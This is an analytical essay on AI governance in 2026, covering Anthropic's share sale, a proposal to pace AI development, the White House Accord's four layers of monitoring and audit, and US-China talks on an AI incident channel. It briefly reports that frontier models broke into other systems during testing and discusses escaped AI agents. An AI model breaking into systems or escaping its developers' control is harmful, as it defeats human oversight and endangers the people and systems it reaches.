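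Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its leaked prospectus, it described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Delaying a public offering gives up some money and publicity, which makes Altman's support for pacing a little more credible, but raising $30 billion privately would relieve much of the financial pressure.

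### How Washington and Beijing replied

Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that China would not pause, and President Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax". China's foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

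Bessent's prediction about China was probably right, but China had little reason to accept the offer. Amodei wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and to continue restricting chip exports. If two countries slow down equally, the one that is seven months behind can expect to stay behind, and tighter chip controls could put it further behind. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China, having spent years narrowing the gap, was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. We therefore can't infer from Beijing's refusal of this plan how it would respond to one that didn't protect an American lead.

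China published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework within about a week of Amodei's essay, but it is very unlikely to have been responding to him. The earlier versions had also come out in September, and officials could hardly have drafted this one in a few days. The new version covers autonomous agents, cybersecurity threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement, and the researcher Gabriel Wagner sees more common ground with Amodei than people might assume. Experts in China and the United States may have reached similar conclusions because they were looking at similar models.

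### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

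1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own check.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company deals with them.

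The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The accord could still improve safety. Its first layer covers training as well as release, so it addresses the kind of accident that OpenAI and Anthropic had while testing their models. But it creates no new legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". The outside auditors report to the company's own board, so the public might never learn what they find. The accord also sets no limit on the speed of development, which is the most important omission for Amodei's proposal. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

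The accord has no Chinese signatory and contains no commitments for developers abroad. It was mainly a response to American events, and its clause about models breaking into systems came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed such incidents. The timing is also consistent with a political motive, since a voluntary accord would let the president respond to public alarm without supporting new legislation.

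Several Chinese companies adopted stricter release practices that autumn, including Tencent, which published its first long system card. They were not necessarily following the Americans. Zhipu had already delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, before either the accord or Amodei's essay. Chinese companies also had reasons of their own, since their models had become much better at hacking and their regulators were considering stricter rules for open weights.

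Neither country showed an obvious slowdown in November, when leading developers in both released new models. This is weak evidence that the companies ignored the call for pacing, because they had probably begun developing those models before September. Spending on training runs that began after the essay would be a better test, but companies rarely publish it.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

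The American and Chinese governments had begun to discuss AI months before Amodei's essay. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, an American official said the leaders might consider "a channel of communication on AI matters" (Axios, *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026). After the visit, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

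Analysts disagreed about the value of this. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found little sign of progress on the main disputes. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described a lasting dialogue as more important than immediate breakthroughs.

Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that when Xi visited Washington in September, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed the channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

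A quick message through such a channel could stop a government from mistaking a break-in by escaped AI agents for a hostile attack. But in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A government also can't report an escape if the company running the agents doesn't know about it.

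The American government also sought to limit the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Within a week of the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president took a more negative position.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according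 to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Bessent described the agreement on human involvement in military decisions in an interview where he also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Both governments could therefore accept a narrow limit on military AI while their companies continued to compete. Neither government promised to change what developers must test or how fast they may advance.

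The Shenzhen meeting is also evidence in the dispute over whether pressure helps or hinders cooperation. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith unless the United States combines a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. Ding expects tighter controls to undermine cooperation. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting, and the leaders still agreed on guardrails. This counts against the strongest version of Ding's argument, that new controls would end the talks. But it gives McGuire little support, because the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel before the new rules.

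China's response to looser controls also differed from what a simple race model would predict. The United States allows China to buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, but Bessent reported few orders and thinks China is trying to build its own chips instead. Chinese leaders may have concluded that the United States could restrict chips again, in which case relaxing a control would not simply reverse the effect of imposing it.
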